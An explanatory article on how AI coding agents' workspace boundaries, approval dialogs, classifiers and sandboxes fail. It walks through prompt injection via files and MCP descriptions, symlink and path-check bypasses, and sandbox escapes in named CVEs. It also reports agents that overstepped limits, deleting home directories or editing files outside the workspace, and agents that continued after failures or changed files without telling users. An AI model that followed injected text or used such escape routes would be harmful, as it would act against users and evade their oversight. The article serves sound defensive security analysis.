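# Filesystem and interface security weaknesses in AI coding and agent tools

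## How a coding agent works with files, and what is meant to keep it in the workspace

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read, edit and run files for a user. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, the Cursor editor, and the Copilot agent in Microsoft's VS Code. The user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent looks through the project, changes files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Users generally expect it to work inside one project folder, called the workspace, and to ask before doing anything risky.

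In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found many ways for that expectation to fail. An agent can write outside the folder, or create a harmless-looking file that another program later runs as code. An approval dialog can describe one action while the machine carries out another. Programmers have known about most of these kinds of flaws for decades, but who can trigger them has changed. Following one file edit from the user's request to the disk makes this easier to see.

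### Paths, directories and links

Files sit in directories (folders), which sit in other directories, up to a single top directory that Linux and macOS write as "/". A path gives the route to a file. `/home/ana/shop/config/app.json` is an absolute path because it starts from the top. `config/app.json` is a relative path. It starts from the working directory, which every running program has, so it leads to a different file if the program is started somewhere else. Two dots mean "one directory up", so `/home/ana/shop/../notes.txt` leads to `/home/ana/notes.txt`, which is outside the shop folder even though the original path begins with `/home/ana/shop`.

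Symbolic links make this worse. A symbolic link is a directory entry that holds another path, and the operating system redirects most operations to that path. If `config` in Ana's project is a link to `/home/ana/settings`, a program that writes to `/home/ana/shop/config/app.json` changes `/home/ana/settings/app.json`, usually with no sign that the write was redirected. Links have legitimate uses. On macOS even `/etc`, the directory for system settings, is a link to `/private/etc`, as Anthropic notes in its documentation of permission rules.

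A file's canonical path is its real location, with all links and ".." parts resolved. Any program that checks whether a file lies inside a folder has to use canonical paths, because links and ".." parts in a requested path can lead outside that folder.

### From the sentence to the disk

Suppose Ana types "add a setting to the config file". The model only takes in and produces text, so it has no direct access to her disk. The program around it, called the harness, sends it her sentence, the earlier conversation and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here, the call is a request to read `config/app.json`. The harness checks the call, reads the file and sends the contents back as text. The model then proposes a second call, an edit to the same path that adds the setting.

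The harness now decides whether to allow the edit. In Claude Code, it checks the user's permission rules in a fixed order (deny, then ask, then allow) and applies the first that matches. Anthropic says the harness, not the model, enforces these rules. A prompt may influence what the model attempts, but it doesn't change what the harness allows. If a path runs through a link, Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it resolves to. An allow rule applies only if both match, while a deny rule applies if either does. When the tool opens the approved file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

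An approval dialog may then appear, depending on the rules and the mode. For a shell command (a line of text that the operating system's command interpreter runs), Claude Code shows a brief description such as "Run the test suite", then the command, then the choices. Ana can say yes once, say yes and stop further questions about similar commands, or say no. She sees the text of the request before the action runs. The action's effect, meaning what it changes or reads on the machine, can depend on links and the working directory, which the text may not mention.

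Finally, a process (a running program) opens the file. If the model used a file tool, the harness's own function for reading or writing a file, the harness opens it. A shell command runs as a new process, which may start others. In a local session, these processes run on the user's machine, as Microsoft's *Use tools with agents* states for VS Code, and normally under the user's account. Ana's agent has no separate account, so the operating system checks whether Ana may write to the file. She may, and the write goes ahead. Anthropic accordingly describes Claude Code's folder boundary as a permission prompt, and warns that a shell command the user has approved can write anywhere the user can.

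The model could also have proposed a shell command to edit the file instead of using the file tool. The result on disk would be the same, but the request would have gone through different checks.

### The four barriers

Four mechanisms stand between the model's proposal and an unwanted change to the machine.

| Barrier | What it decides | When it acts | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace trust | Whether the project's own configuration takes effect | Once, when the user opens the folder | The harness or the editor |
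| Containment check | Whether a path lies inside the workspace | Before a file tool reads or writes | The harness |
| Approval dialog | Whether one particular action goes ahead | Before the action, if the settings call for a question | The harness, on the user's answer |
| Sandbox | What a process may read, write or reach | While the process runs, at each attempt | The operating system |

Workspace trust exists because projects can carry settings for the tools that open them, and some of those settings expand what the tools may do. A project's Claude Code settings, for example, can list actions to run without asking or extra directories for the agent to use. Claude Code applies these only after the user accepts a trust dialog that lists them, but it applies rules that only restrict the agent immediately. In a repository (a project whose history the version-control program Git records), accepting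 once covers everything except other repositories nested inside. Scripted runs never show the dialog. The French AI company Mistral uses a similar design in its agent Vibe, and warns that the dialog doesn't analyze the project's files, so users have to review them themselves. The editor Zed added workspace trust only in December 2025, and Zed (2025) describes it as a first step towards secure defaults.

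The containment check often only prompts the user for permission, although it sounds like the strictest of the four. In Claude Code's Manual mode, for example, the user sees a dialog when a file tool tries to access something outside the folder, and can allow it. The check is also ordinary code, whose developers had to anticipate links, ".." parts and odd path formats.

A sandbox restricts a command even if someone misreads the request to run it. Claude Code uses the existing isolation systems Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and their limits also apply to every process that a command starts. Approving a command doesn't widen these limits, a point that Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* makes about that editor's sandbox.

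A sandbox may not cover all of an agent's tools, so the limits on a request depend on which tool the model picks. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide, Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands, while the built-in file tools go through the permission rules instead. Putting the file tools behind the same limits requires running all of Claude Code inside a sandbox or container. Anthropic gives the same advice for tool servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Zed's sandbox similarly covers the terminal and web-fetching tools but not the edit tool.

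### How outside text gets a say

The model receives the user's request, the files it reads and the web pages it fetches as text. Prompt injection is text, in a file or web page for example, that the model treats as an instruction. *Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a survey of eight coding agents, found that three put a listing of the project's files into every prompt, so a file name alone could contain the injection.

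Instruction files give an attacker a more direct way to influence the agent. The agent reads these project files, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, as guidance at the start, and anyone who can change the project can change them. All eight agents in the survey took instructions from such files in the workspace, and only one told the user it had done so.

An MCP server is a separate program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It might give the agent access to a database or a company's bug tracker. The model reads the server's descriptions of its tools, so those descriptions can also carry instructions. When the agent uses a tool, the server's code runs. Anthropic advises users to write their own servers or use ones from providers they trust, and says it doesn't security-audit any of them.

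All this makes some very old file bugs more serious. To attack through a symbolic link, someone used to have to plant the link on the victim's machine where a program would later write, or get the program to start in a directory the attacker chose. Another user of a shared server might manage that, but an outsider seldom could on a personal laptop, so developers had some excuse for treating such bugs as a low priority.

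With a coding agent, the outsider mainly needs to get text in front of the model. Text in a web page or bug report can lead the agent to create the link or change directory using Ana's account, though the model may not act on it. A downloaded project can also contain its own links. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before any command that moves to another directory and then runs Git there, even when both parts of the command only read data, because Git can execute hooks it finds in that directory.

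Public records of these flaws use three abbreviations. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is a catalogue of weakness types. CVE, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a register that gives each flaw its own number. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity from 0 to 10, based partly on how much access the attacker must already have.

### Default settings in 2026

Most people probably never change their agent's default settings, so the defaults matter a good deal. By default, agents used to ask for approval at every step, but they now take many steps without asking.

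| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mode | Auto mode | Auto preset, for folders under version control | Auto-review |
| Edits inside the workspace | No question; a classifier reviews writes to protected paths such as `.git` | No question; a few configuration folders stay read-only | No question, except for configuration files |
| Writes outside it | A classifier reviews them | The user has to approve | The user has to approve |
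| Sandbox for shell commands | Off until the user turns it on | On | On, for commands that can work inside it |
| Workspace trust | Dialog in interactive sessions | Read-only until the user trusts the folder, in some setups | Off |

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, then allows reads and ordinary edits in the working directory without review. The first time a file tool reads outside that directory, Claude Code asks the user whether to keep allowing such reads. Everything else goes to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

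The harness removes tool results from the classifier's input, so hostile text in a file can't reach the classifier directly. But the input still includes the contents of CLAUDE.md, and in a project downloaded from a stranger, the stranger may have written that file. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Users can instead select the older Manual mode, in which only reads run without approval.

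Codex relies on the operating system instead. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its sandbox limits writes to the workspace and temporary directories such as `/tmp`, and blocks network access. Inside the workspace, the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders stay read-only. When Codex needs to exceed these limits, it asks the user for approval by default, although OpenAI also offers a reviewer agent that can answer in the user's place. Old tutorials can be out of date. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had removed the `--full-auto` flag, which many scripts relied on, and retired an approval policy named `untrusted`. OpenAI's page still listed both in June.

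Cursor combines the two approaches. In Auto-review, the recommended default since May 2026, calls on the user's allowlist run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox when possible, and a classifier judges the rest. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the rest includes any command that needs to write outside the workspace. By default, though, the agent may read files anywhere on the machine without approval. Cursor did not add a setting that makes the agent ask first until October 2026.

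This fits poorly with the statement in Cursor's *Agent Security* that terminal commands need approval by default. The same page calls the run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary", which seems fair. It also says that workspace trust is off by default and that its restricted mode breaks the AI features. Cursor advises users to open projects they don't trust in a basic text editor.

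VS Code also separates approvals from sandboxing. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* says that approvals determine whether an action runs without confirmation, while sandboxing limits what a terminal command can access after approval. Even under the Manual permissions setting, rules and saved approvals can let some actions run without confirmation. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* adds that the extra approval step for sensitive files isn't a filesystem restriction.

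### The eight agents of 2025

The *Takedown* survey describes these tools as they were a year earlier. Its researchers, at the Korean university KAIST, placed a proxy between each agent and its model to record the messages, read the source code of the five open-source agents, and reverse-engineered what they could of the others. They considered one attacker who controls files inside the workspace and another who has no access to the machine and waits for the agent to fetch poisoned content.

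The paper reports 15 security issues. Chaining them made it possible to run arbitrary commands on five of the eight agents and extract data from across the machine on four, in both cases without the user's approval. The paper withholds the agents' names because disclosure to the vendors was still under way, so readers cannot check its findings against current versions.

By default, six of the eight agents asked the user before running terminal commands, and one never asked. The eighth, A3, let the model decide whether a command needed approval. The model gave that decision in the same output as the command, so injected text could turn off the approval request. Claude Code now has a separate classifier that doesn't see tool results, which is a clear improvement on A3's design, although it still receives the text of CLAUDE.md. The classifier also replaces a person's decision with a model's,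 which most of the 2025 agents did not do by default.

The file tools did worse than the dialogs. Three agents read files outside the workspace without asking, and one of those also wrote there. Lee and colleagues write that every agent but one mishandled links that pointed out of the workspace. That means six of seven, because A6 had no file tools to test. Five of those six did not let a file tool write to an ordinary outside path without approval, but a link inside the project bypassed that restriction.

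## Symbolic links that carry a file operation out of the workspace

The symbolic links that defeated most agents in the *Takedown* survey rely on how an operating system normally looks up a path.

### How the system walks a path

The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes how the system resolves a path. It starts from the root directory or the working directory and looks up each part of the path between slashes in turn. If the part is a directory, the next lookup happens there. If it's a symbolic link, the system first resolves the path stored in the link, then continues from wherever that path ends. The stored path can itself contain links, so Linux follows at most 40 links per path before returning an error, which prevents circular links from causing an endless lookup.

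Unlike the earlier parts, the last part of the path can be a file, and it doesn't have to exist yet, because the program may be about to create it.

Suppose Ana has two projects, `/home/ana/shop` and `/home/ana/garden`. She once put a link called `notes.txt` in the shop project so that she could reach her gardening to-do list from there. The link holds the text `../garden/todo.txt`. Months later, having forgotten about this, she asks her agent to empty `notes.txt` and start a list for the shop. If the harness simply opens `notes.txt` for writing, the following happens:

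1. The system looks up `notes.txt` in `/home/ana/shop` and finds a symbolic link.
2. It reads the stored path, `../garden/todo.txt`. This is a relative path, so the walk starts from the directory that holds the link, whatever the program's working directory is.
3. The two dots lead up to `/home/ana`, and `garden` leads down into the other project.
4. The system finds `todo.txt` there, an ordinary file, and opens it.

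The harness then replaces the contents, erasing Ana's gardening list. The agent reports that it has updated `notes.txt`, which is true but incomplete. If she opens `notes.txt` to check, she sees the list she asked for.

The operating system allows the write because Ana's account has permission to write to `todo.txt`. Linux ignores an ordinary link's own permissions when making this check, according to the manual page *symlink(7)*. A link only gets around rules that the harness has added, such as the rule that the agent should stay in the shop project. It doesn't give anyone access to a file that their account couldn't already reach.

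### How a link gets into the project

Ana made her link herself, but a link can also come with a project. A symbolic link is one of the five types of directory entry that Git records, and it has the code 120000, where a regular file has 100644. Git stores the link's text the same way it stores a file's contents. When someone clones the repository (makes a local copy of it), Git normally recreates the link on disk, according to its configuration reference (Debian's *core.adoc*).

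The repository stores only the link's target path. The operating system looks up that path on the machine that holds the clone, so a link to `/etc/passwd`, the list of accounts on a Unix machine, leads to the cloner's own list. Personal files are harder for a stranger to target because `~`, the shell's abbreviation for the home directory, doesn't work inside a link. The stranger has to guess either the account name or how deep in the home directory the clone will sit.

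Windows users have some accidental protection because Git for Windows leaves symbolic links off by default. carlson (2025) confirmed this on Git's mailing list in *Update symlinks after changing core.symlinks*, noting that links on Windows require elevated rights. With the setting off, Git writes a small text file containing the path instead of creating a link. An agent that opens this file reads the path as text and isn't redirected to another location.

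The agent can also create a link during the session with one short shell command. It may have a good reason, such as sharing a large folder of libraries between two copies of a project, or it may be following injected text. Inspecting the repository before opening it won't reveal such a link, and neither will a scan that the harness runs once at startup, because the link doesn't exist yet.

### Links in parent directories, hard links and junctions

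`notes.txt` is a link to a single file and is the last part of the requested path. In the earlier example, where Ana asked to edit `config/app.json`, the `config` link pointed to a directory and was in the middle of the path.

A program that checks only whether the last part of a path is a link will catch `notes.txt` but miss `config/app.json`, because the link there is `config`, and `app.json` is an ordinary file in another folder. Nearly every system call follows links in the earlier parts of a path without reporting them. *symlink(7)* gives one exception, `openat2`, which lets a program refuse them. A single directory link also redirects every path beneath it, including paths to files that don't exist yet.

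A hard link is a second name for the same file. Unlike a symbolic link, it holds no path to resolve, so it defeats even a check that uses canonical paths. If a file has one name inside the workspace and another outside, the inside name is already canonical and passes the check, but writing to it changes the file that the outside name refers to.

Hard links are more limited than symbolic links. They can't refer to directories or to files on another filesystem, and Git has no entry type for them, so a clone can't contain one that leads out of the project. A shell command can still create one, though. In April 2026 the vulnerability database GCVE carried an advisory about ONNX, a format for sharing machine-learning models, whose validator checked only for symbolic links and let hard links through. According to the advisory, the validator could have checked the file's link count, which is the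 number of names the file has. A count above one is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because some package managers use hard links to save disk space.

Windows also has junctions, which connect one directory to another. According to Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions*, a junction can lead to a different local drive, but not to a network drive or a single file. A junction poses the same problem for a containment check as a symbolic link to a directory, and a developer who tests only for symbolic links may miss junctions.

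### Reading, writing, moving and deleting

The operation and the link's position in the path determine what happens to the destination. The table follows the Linux rules in *symlink(7)*.

| Operation | On `notes.txt`, itself a link | On `config/app.json`, where `config` is a link |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns the destination's contents | Returns the contents of the file in the other folder |
| Write | Changes the destination | Changes the file in the other folder |
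| Move or rename | Moves the link and leaves the destination alone | Moves the file in the other folder |
| Delete | Removes the link and leaves the destination alone | Deletes the file in the other folder |

So deleting `notes.txt` would not have harmed Ana's gardening list, but emptying it did. Moving a link can cause problems later. If its stored path is relative, the system will resolve that path from a different directory the next time the link is used, and the link may break or lead to another file.

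Writing is also less predictable than the table suggests, because many programs save a file by writing a complete new copy and renaming it over the old name. Renaming acts on the link itself, so this replaces the link with an ordinary file and leaves the file it pointed to untouched. Two harnesses can therefore receive the same edit request and change different files, depending on how they save.

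Commands that work through a whole folder usually don't follow links to directories. For example, `rm -r`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, removes the links it finds but not what they point to. Programs that do their own deleting may follow the links. *Junction addon directories have their contents nuked when loadin preferences from previous* is a user's bug report about the 3D graphics program Blender, version 3.2.1. The user had installed an add-on as a junction, a Windows link to a directory, and Blender deleted the contents of the linked folder during the move to a new version. No AI was involved, but an agent that runs a program with such a bug can trigger it too.

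### A deny rule that missed the destination

*CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026), from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Claude Code before version 2.1.7 that let symbolic links bypass the deny rules in a user's settings. If a user had denied access to a file such as `/etc/passwd`, Claude Code could still read it through a symbolic link that it could access. In effect, the rule applied to the link's name, while the operating system opened the file the link pointed to.

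Terra Security, which found the flaw, describes a possible attack in *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface*. A repository contains a symbolic link named `test.py`, which looks like an ordinary source file but points to a restricted one. Misleading comments in the project give the agent a reason to inspect it. When a user makes a routine request for a code review, the agent opens `test.py`, and the contents of the restricted file enter the conversation with the model.

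An attacker would still have to get the file's contents from the conversation to somewhere they can read them, which may be part of why the flaw scored only 2.3 out of 10. MITRE's register entry, *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no exploitation on the day of publication.

The deny rule failed because of an ordinary bug that Anthropic could fix in a new version. Terra, which sells security testing, presents the case as an attack on meaning rather than on code and argues that agents are risky because they work as designed, which seems wrong for this flaw. The comments may well explain why the model requested the file, but a deny rule is supposed to hold no matter what the model requests.

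Anthropic had already fixed a nearly identical bug. In October 2025, four months earlier, the company published an advisory, listed in the open vulnerability database OSV as *GHSA-66m2-gx93-v996* (2025). Claude Code had failed to account for symbolic links when checking deny rules, and version 1.0.120 fixed this. Neither advisory explains whether the first fix missed a case or a later change undid it. Claude Code now checks deny rules against both the link and its destination.

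### A link made inside the sandbox and a write made outside it

The more serious flaw, CVE-2026-39861, involved two processes with different limits: a shell command inside Claude Code's sandbox, and the main Claude Code process, which does the file tools' work outside it. Anthropic's advisory, which OSV republishes as OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), describes how the two could combine:

1. Injected text leads the agent to run a command inside the sandbox.
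2. The command creates a symbolic link in the workspace that points to a location outside it. The sandbox permits this.
3. Claude Code later writes to a path that goes through the link. The main process does the writing.
4. The operating system follows the link, and the file ends up outside the workspace. The user sees no request for confirmation.

The sandbox allows the second step because creating a link only adds an entry to a workspace folder, where the command can write, and the outside path is just text in that entry. If the sandboxed command had then tried to write through the link, the sandbox would have stopped it, because the operating system applies the limits to the write's actual destination. The main process had no such limits, and its own check missed the redirection.

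According to NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, the command and the main process could together write to arbitrary locations outside the workspace, though neither could do so alone. This might let an attacker run code outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.64, and the advisory appeared in April 2026.

A sandbox around one process doesn't protect against writes made by another. The sandbox confined the command, but the command still influenced where an unconfined program would later write. Anything a sandboxed command leaves in the workspace can become input for less restricted programs, so the main process has to treat the workspace as untrusted, even if every command that touched it ran under restrictions.

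The advisory describes the flaw as the sandbox's failure to prevent the link. Blocking such links would close this route, but a cloned repository can supply a link without any command running. Checking the real destination at the moment of each write covers both cases. Running all of Claude Code inside one sandbox would also help, if that sandbox blocks writes to the destination.

OSV lists two severity scores for the flaw, 10.0 under CVSS 3.1 and 7.7 under CVSS 4.0. The higher score is based on an attack that needs no user involvement, while the lower one reflects some preconditions and passive user involvement. The lower score fits better with the advisory, which says that reliable exploitation required getting untrusted content in front of the model.

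OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* describes a later link flaw in Claude Code's handling of worktrees, which are additional working copies of one Git repository. If a user cloned a malicious repository and ran Claude Code on it, the repository could use links, together with a Git feature that runs a program, to overwrite files in the user's home directory and run code outside the macOS sandbox. Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw. Other link problems arise when a path check returns the wrong result, as in CVE-2026-50549, or when an approval dialog doesn't show where a write will land, as in the GhostApproval cases.

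### Accidents with no attacker

Agents also damage files outside the project when nobody is attacking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and in 42% of those the harm reached beyond the project. This figure mixes accidents with attacks that researchers staged, and it doesn't measure how often agents affect files outside the project in normal use, since people don't report sessions that went well. But it does suggest that when something goes badly wrong, the harm often extends beyond the project folder.

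In 27 of the 290 reports, the model understood the task but used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell expands an unquoted tilde to the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. In another report, misplaced quotation marks made a command wipe an entire drive. A person skimming either command could easily have approved it.

OpenAI described a related mistake in July 2026, after investigating what it called a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), this happened most often when users had given Codex full access, with no sandbox and no automatic review. The model tried to redefine `$HOME`, which normally holds the path of the home directory, to point to a temporary folder, but it deleted the real home directory by mistake.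 The text of a command that deletes `$HOME` doesn't show which directory will be removed, because that depends on the variable's value when the command runs.

An agent can also be wrong about whether a folder exists. In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta reported losing files to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1178*). He had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen because a move command may rename a file to the destination folder's name if that folder is missing, so each file replaces the one before it.

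None of these accidents depended on a symbolic link. A user's report on Cursor's forum, *Agent modifies git internal files outside workspace, corrupting worktree references*, describes a case closer to one. Git keeps a small file for each worktree that holds the path to it and works rather like a link. Cursor's agent changed the path in one of these files, which lay outside the workspace, without telling the user. The source code edits went into a copy that Cursor managed instead of the user's actual project, and it became unclear which version the user was compiling and running. The user had to restore the Git file by hand and delete the extra copy.

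## Path checks that give the wrong answer

To keep a file tool inside the workspace, a harness has to work out where each requested path really leads. This containment check is only a few lines of code, but the flaws published in 2025 and 2026 show that there are many ways to get it wrong.

### The check in four steps

Suppose Ana has a project in `/home/ana/app`, and the model asks to write to `config/app.json`. A sound check would go like this:

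1. Take the requested path and, if it's relative, join it to the working directory. Here that gives `/home/ana/app/config/app.json`.
2. Resolve the result to its canonical path.
3. Compare the canonical path with the workspace root, the project's top folder. If the path is the root itself or lies below it, go on. If not, refuse or ask Ana.
4. Open the file and write to it.

The root has to be a canonical path too. On macOS, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a check that resolved the requested path but not the root would refuse every file in a project under `/tmp`. Users notice this mistake within minutes, but a check that wrongly allows a path can go unnoticed until somebody looks for the error, because everything appears to work.

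Gemini CLI checks whether a path is inside the workspace in the code of its file tool, according to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems. Claude Code also depends on this check, because it must recognize that a path is outside the workspace before it can ask the user about it. If the check is wrong, the dialog may not appear.

### Comparing text instead of folders

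The easiest way to write step 3 is to test whether the path begins with the text of the root. This correctly rejects `/home/ana/photos` and accepts `/home/ana/app/config/app.json`. But Ana also keeps an old copy of her project in `/home/ana/app-backup`, which also begins with `/home/ana/app`. The test therefore accepts every file in the backup, even though that folder is outside the root.

A small change fixes this. The check can compare the paths one component at a time, so that `app-backup` doesn't match `app`, or it can add a slash to the end of the root before comparing, since `/home/ana/app-backup` doesn't begin with `/home/ana/app/`.

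Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server had this bug. The server gives applications such as Claude Desktop tools to list, read and write files, and the user chooses the allowed directories during setup. Beber's *EscapeRoute*, a report for the security company Cymulate, showed that the server checked each request by testing whether its path started with the path of an allowed directory. OSV's *Model Context Protocol Servers Vulnerable to Path Validation Bypass* (2025) confirms that this flaw, CVE-2025-53110, gave access to unintended files whose paths shared a prefix with an allowed directory.

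By itself, the bug exposes only folders whose names begin with the name of an allowed folder. But an attacker who can use the server's tools can also create such a folder, which matters for a second flaw described below. In one of Beber's tests, the server carried out Claude's request to use a folder that wasn't allowed. Claude then checked the list of allowed directories and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability.

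The sources differ slightly on which versions include the fix. OSV lists 0.6.4 and 2025.7.01 as fixed, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists versions before 0.6.3 and 2025.7.1 as affected. GitLab advises users to install 2025.7.1, which includes the fix according to both sources. Anthropic released it on July 1, 2025, three months after Beber's report.

Five weeks later, MITRE's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025), the public record for CVE-2025-54794, described the same mistake in Claude Code. Versions before 0.2.111 matched path prefixes when they should have compared canonical paths. An attacker needed a folder whose path began with the working directory's path, or the ability to create one, and a way to get untrusted content into the model's context. The flaw scored 7.7 out of 10 despite these requirements. Folders like `app-backup` and `app-old`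 are common on developers' machines, so the first requirement is fairly easy to meet.

### One file, several spellings

A comparison can also fail because several spellings lead to the same file. Windows and macOS normally ignore letter case in filenames, so `Notes.txt` and `notes.txt` open the same file, while Linux usually treats them as two files. Code that compares the names as plain text can therefore work on a developer's Linux machine but fail on a customer's Mac.

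Cursor asks for approval before its agent changes a sensitive file such as `.cursor/mcp.json`, which lists the MCP servers to start. MITRE's *Cursor IDE* (2025), the record for CVE-2025-59944, explains that the check for these files was case-sensitive. On a case-insensitive disk, injected text could get the agent to modify a protected file by writing its path capitalized differently, which could lead to code running on the machine. Lakera, the security company that found the flaw, reports that Cursor 1.7 normalizes paths and ignores case when comparing them.

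Cursor used a case-sensitive comparison to check paths against a list of files to protect, so it allowed any path whose spelling didn't match an entry. The same comparison would have done little harm in a containment check, which allows only paths inside the workspace. If Ana's workspace is `/home/ana/app` and a request arrives for `/home/ana/APP/notes.txt`, the check refuses it, which is inconvenient but safe. A list of forbidden names has to cover every spelling the filesystem accepts, and Windows accepts many.

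Cursor had several more of these flaws. GCVE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025) describes a related one in Cursor's command-line agent. Exploit Intel's *Path Traversal and Remote Code Execution via NTFS Path Quirks* covers odd path forms on NTFS, the usual Windows disk format. Another Exploit Intel entry describes a check that caught a manipulated path written with forward slashes but missed the same manipulation written with backslashes.

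| Flaw | What the check missed | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59944 | Letter case, in the editor | 1.7 |
| CVE-2025-61593 | Sensitive files on case-insensitive disks, in the command-line agent | Written but unreleased on October 3, 2025 |
| CVE-2025-64107 | Backslashes on Windows | 2.0 |
| CVE-2025-64108 | Other NTFS path forms | 2.0 |

Resolving the path first removes many of these variants, because the system can return the name as the disk stores it. But a file that doesn't exist yet has no stored name. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which proposes a way to confine coding agents, therefore ignores letter case in its rules, since a new file keeps the capitalization the agent requested and other programs will later open it with any capitalization. On a Linux disk, this sometimes blocks a file whose name differs from a protected one only in case, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

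### Paths that the check cannot resolve

Step 2 can also fail outright, usually because the agent is creating a new file. When Ana asks for one, the agent requests a path that doesn't exist yet, and the standard functions for resolving a path return an error. Refusing all such requests would stop the agent from creating anything. Developers therefore add a fallback for new files, and several of the worst flaws come from it.

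The Filesystem MCP Server's second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, involved a symbolic link from an allowed directory to a file elsewhere. The server resolved the link, correctly found that the destination was outside the allowed directories, and raised an error. But the error-handling code treated every error as a sign that the file didn't exist yet, so it checked the parent folder instead. It used the parent of the link rather than of the destination, and because that folder was allowed, the server approved the request. Beber combined this with the prefix flaw to read and write files anywhere the server's account could reach.

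Cursor had a similar fallback. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two flaws that the security company Cato Networks found in the editor, one in how it resolved paths and one in how it set up its sandbox. The path flaw is CVE-2026-50549, officially recorded in MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026). Before writing a file, Cursor resolved the path to confirm that it stayed in the workspace. If the resolution failed, Cursor used the original path and wrote without approval. An agent acting on injected text could create a link in the workspace that pointed outside it, then make the resolution fail. Cursor would then check only the link's own location and write to the file outside the workspace.

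The record describes two ways the resolution can fail. In the first, the link's destination doesn't exist. The system returns the same "no such file" error as it does for a request to create a new file, so the two cases look the same. Opening the link for writing in the ordinary way then creates the missing file at the link's destination. In the second, the path lacks read permission. Read and write permissions are separate, so the check can fail on a path that the tool can still write to.

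A containment check has three possible results: inside, outside and unknown. Code with only a "yes" branch and a "no" branch has to treat unknown as one of them, and Cursor treated it as "yes". This is dangerous because an attacker can deliberately choose a path that produces an unknown result. A wrong approval is also much more harmful than a needless refusal, which only means a question or a retry for Ana. The approved write could replace the helper program that confines Cursor's shell commands. Every later command would then run without a sandbox, and Ana could lose control of her machine.

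A check that refuses too often can wear users down until they approve everything, so it should handle new files properly to leave few cases unknown. It can resolve the nearest parent folder that exists, confirm that no entry already has the new file's name (a broken link counts as an entry), and compare the resulting path with the root. Any other error leaves the path's destination unknown, so the check should refuse or ask the user. Similarly, the design in *Names Are Not Objects* requires approval to read a file with more than one hard link, because it has no way to find the file's other names.

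### A boundary that the model could move

Cursor's sandbox let each shell command write to its working directory, which was normally the project folder. But the model could set a different working directory through an optional input of the tool that runs commands. If it named a folder outside the project, Cursor also let the command write there. Exploiting this flaw, CVE-2026-50548, didn't require a link or an error. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) notes that this flaw, too, allowed an agent to overwrite the sandbox helper.

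Of the four steps, the comparison was sound, but the root came from the request, so the operating system enforced the wrong boundary. A harness should take its limits from something the model can't set, such as the folder the user opened. The model may still need to choose a working directory, for example to run tests in a subfolder, and that choice should go through the containment check like any other path.

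Ravia calls the attack "zero-click", which slightly overstates it, since the user still has to make an ordinary request that leads the agent to a poisoned web page or tool response. Both official records score the flaws at 9.3 under CVSS 4.0, while Cato's report gives 9.8. Neither record listed any known exploitation when it was published.

Cato sent Cursor both flaws on February 19, 2026, and Cursor initially rejected them. The security company Wiz also reported the link flaw on February 27. Wiz's *GhostApproval* gives June 5 as the date of both the CVE number and the fix, but it lists 3.0 as the fixed version, and SiliconANGLE's *Cursor refreshes its vibe coding platform with focus on AI agents* (2026) reported the launch of Cursor 3 on April 2. According to Ravia, Cursor confirmed on June 1 that the link fix had shipped with 3.0, so the fix came in April. MITRE reserved the CVE number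 on June 4 and published the record on June 25. People still using an older version therefore had no CVE record to warn them until twelve weeks after the fix.

### The gap between check and use

Even a correct answer can be out of date by the time the harness opens the file. Resolving a path and opening it are separate requests to the operating system, and another process can change a folder in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Suppose a test script from a stranger's project is still running in the background while the agent writes a report:

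| Moment | Harness | Background script |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves `/home/ana/app/out/report.txt` and finds it inside the workspace | Runs |
| 2 | Prepares to write | Replaces the folder `out` with a link to a folder elsewhere |
| 3 | Opens the same path, which now leads outside | Runs |
| 4 | Writes the report there | Runs |

The text of the path never changes. Opening the canonical path from step 2 of the check doesn't help either, because the system resolves that path again from the start and follows the new link.

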